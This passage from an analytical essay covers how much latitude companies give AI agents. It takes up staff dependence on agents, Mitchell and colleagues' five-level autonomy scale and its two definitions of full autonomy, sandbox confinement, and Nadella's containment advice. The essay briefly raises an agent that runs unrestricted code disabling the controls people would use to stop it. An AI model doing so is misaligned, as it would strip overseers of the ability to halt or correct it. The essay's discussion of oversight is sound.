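A company also becomes more dependent on an agent if its staff forget how to do the work. Mateescu cites Gerlich's survey of 666 people, in which frequent users of AI tools tended to show weaker critical thinking. The survey did not study agents, and the association may have other causes. Regardless of that finding, if nobody at the billing company can correct an invoice by hand, the company may leave the agent with broad access simply because it has no other way to send out bills.

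A company that can't replace its agent may grant it latitude for much the same reason as an employer who fears a strike. The company can reduce this dependence by testing a second model on past work and having employees handle some cases themselves, though both take time that the agent was supposed to save.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, and prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control. They reviewed AI products and research, then considered how greater autonomy affects values such as accuracy, safety and privacy. They found that risks to people rise as users hand over more control. Some benefits rise too, because a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks and needs less guidance.

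Their scale has five levels. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on how the program runs. Over the next three, the model gains control first over which path the program takes, then over how it uses tools, and then over whether it continues to another step. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

People value making some of their own decisions, so an employer that takes away a worker's discretion may harm the worker even if output rises. Mitchell and colleagues see no comparable benefit to weigh against the risks of giving current AI agents latitude, because they doubt that these agents have the mental states usually associated with genuine agency. On this view, a company that limits its agent has to consider only what people lose.

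The main difficulty is deciding what counts as fully autonomous, because the paper defines it in two ways. Its scale requires only that a model write and run new code, which coding agents now do routinely. Its text requires that the agent be able to do this "beyond predefined constraints". Codex in workspace-write mode would meet the first definition, but not the second if its sandbox successfully confines it.

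The argument is stronger under the stricter definition, because an agent that can run any code without limits may be able to disable the controls that people would use to stop it. A broad warning against agents that write code is less convincing, because the danger depends so much on what the code can reach. An agent that only calls a ready-made payment tool ranks lower on the scale than one that writes its own programs, but it can do more damage than a code-writing agent confined to a sealed sandbox.

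Nadella would probably accept much of Mitchell and colleagues' argument, since he also wants people to be able to stop a model at any time. They disagree mainly about where to begin. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers not to build agents that can escape human control, while Nadella tells companies to assume that any advanced model could be compromised and to contain it. A company that buys its agents has little say over what developers build, so it can follow Nadella's advice more easily. But its containment has to work against whatever agents developers sell.
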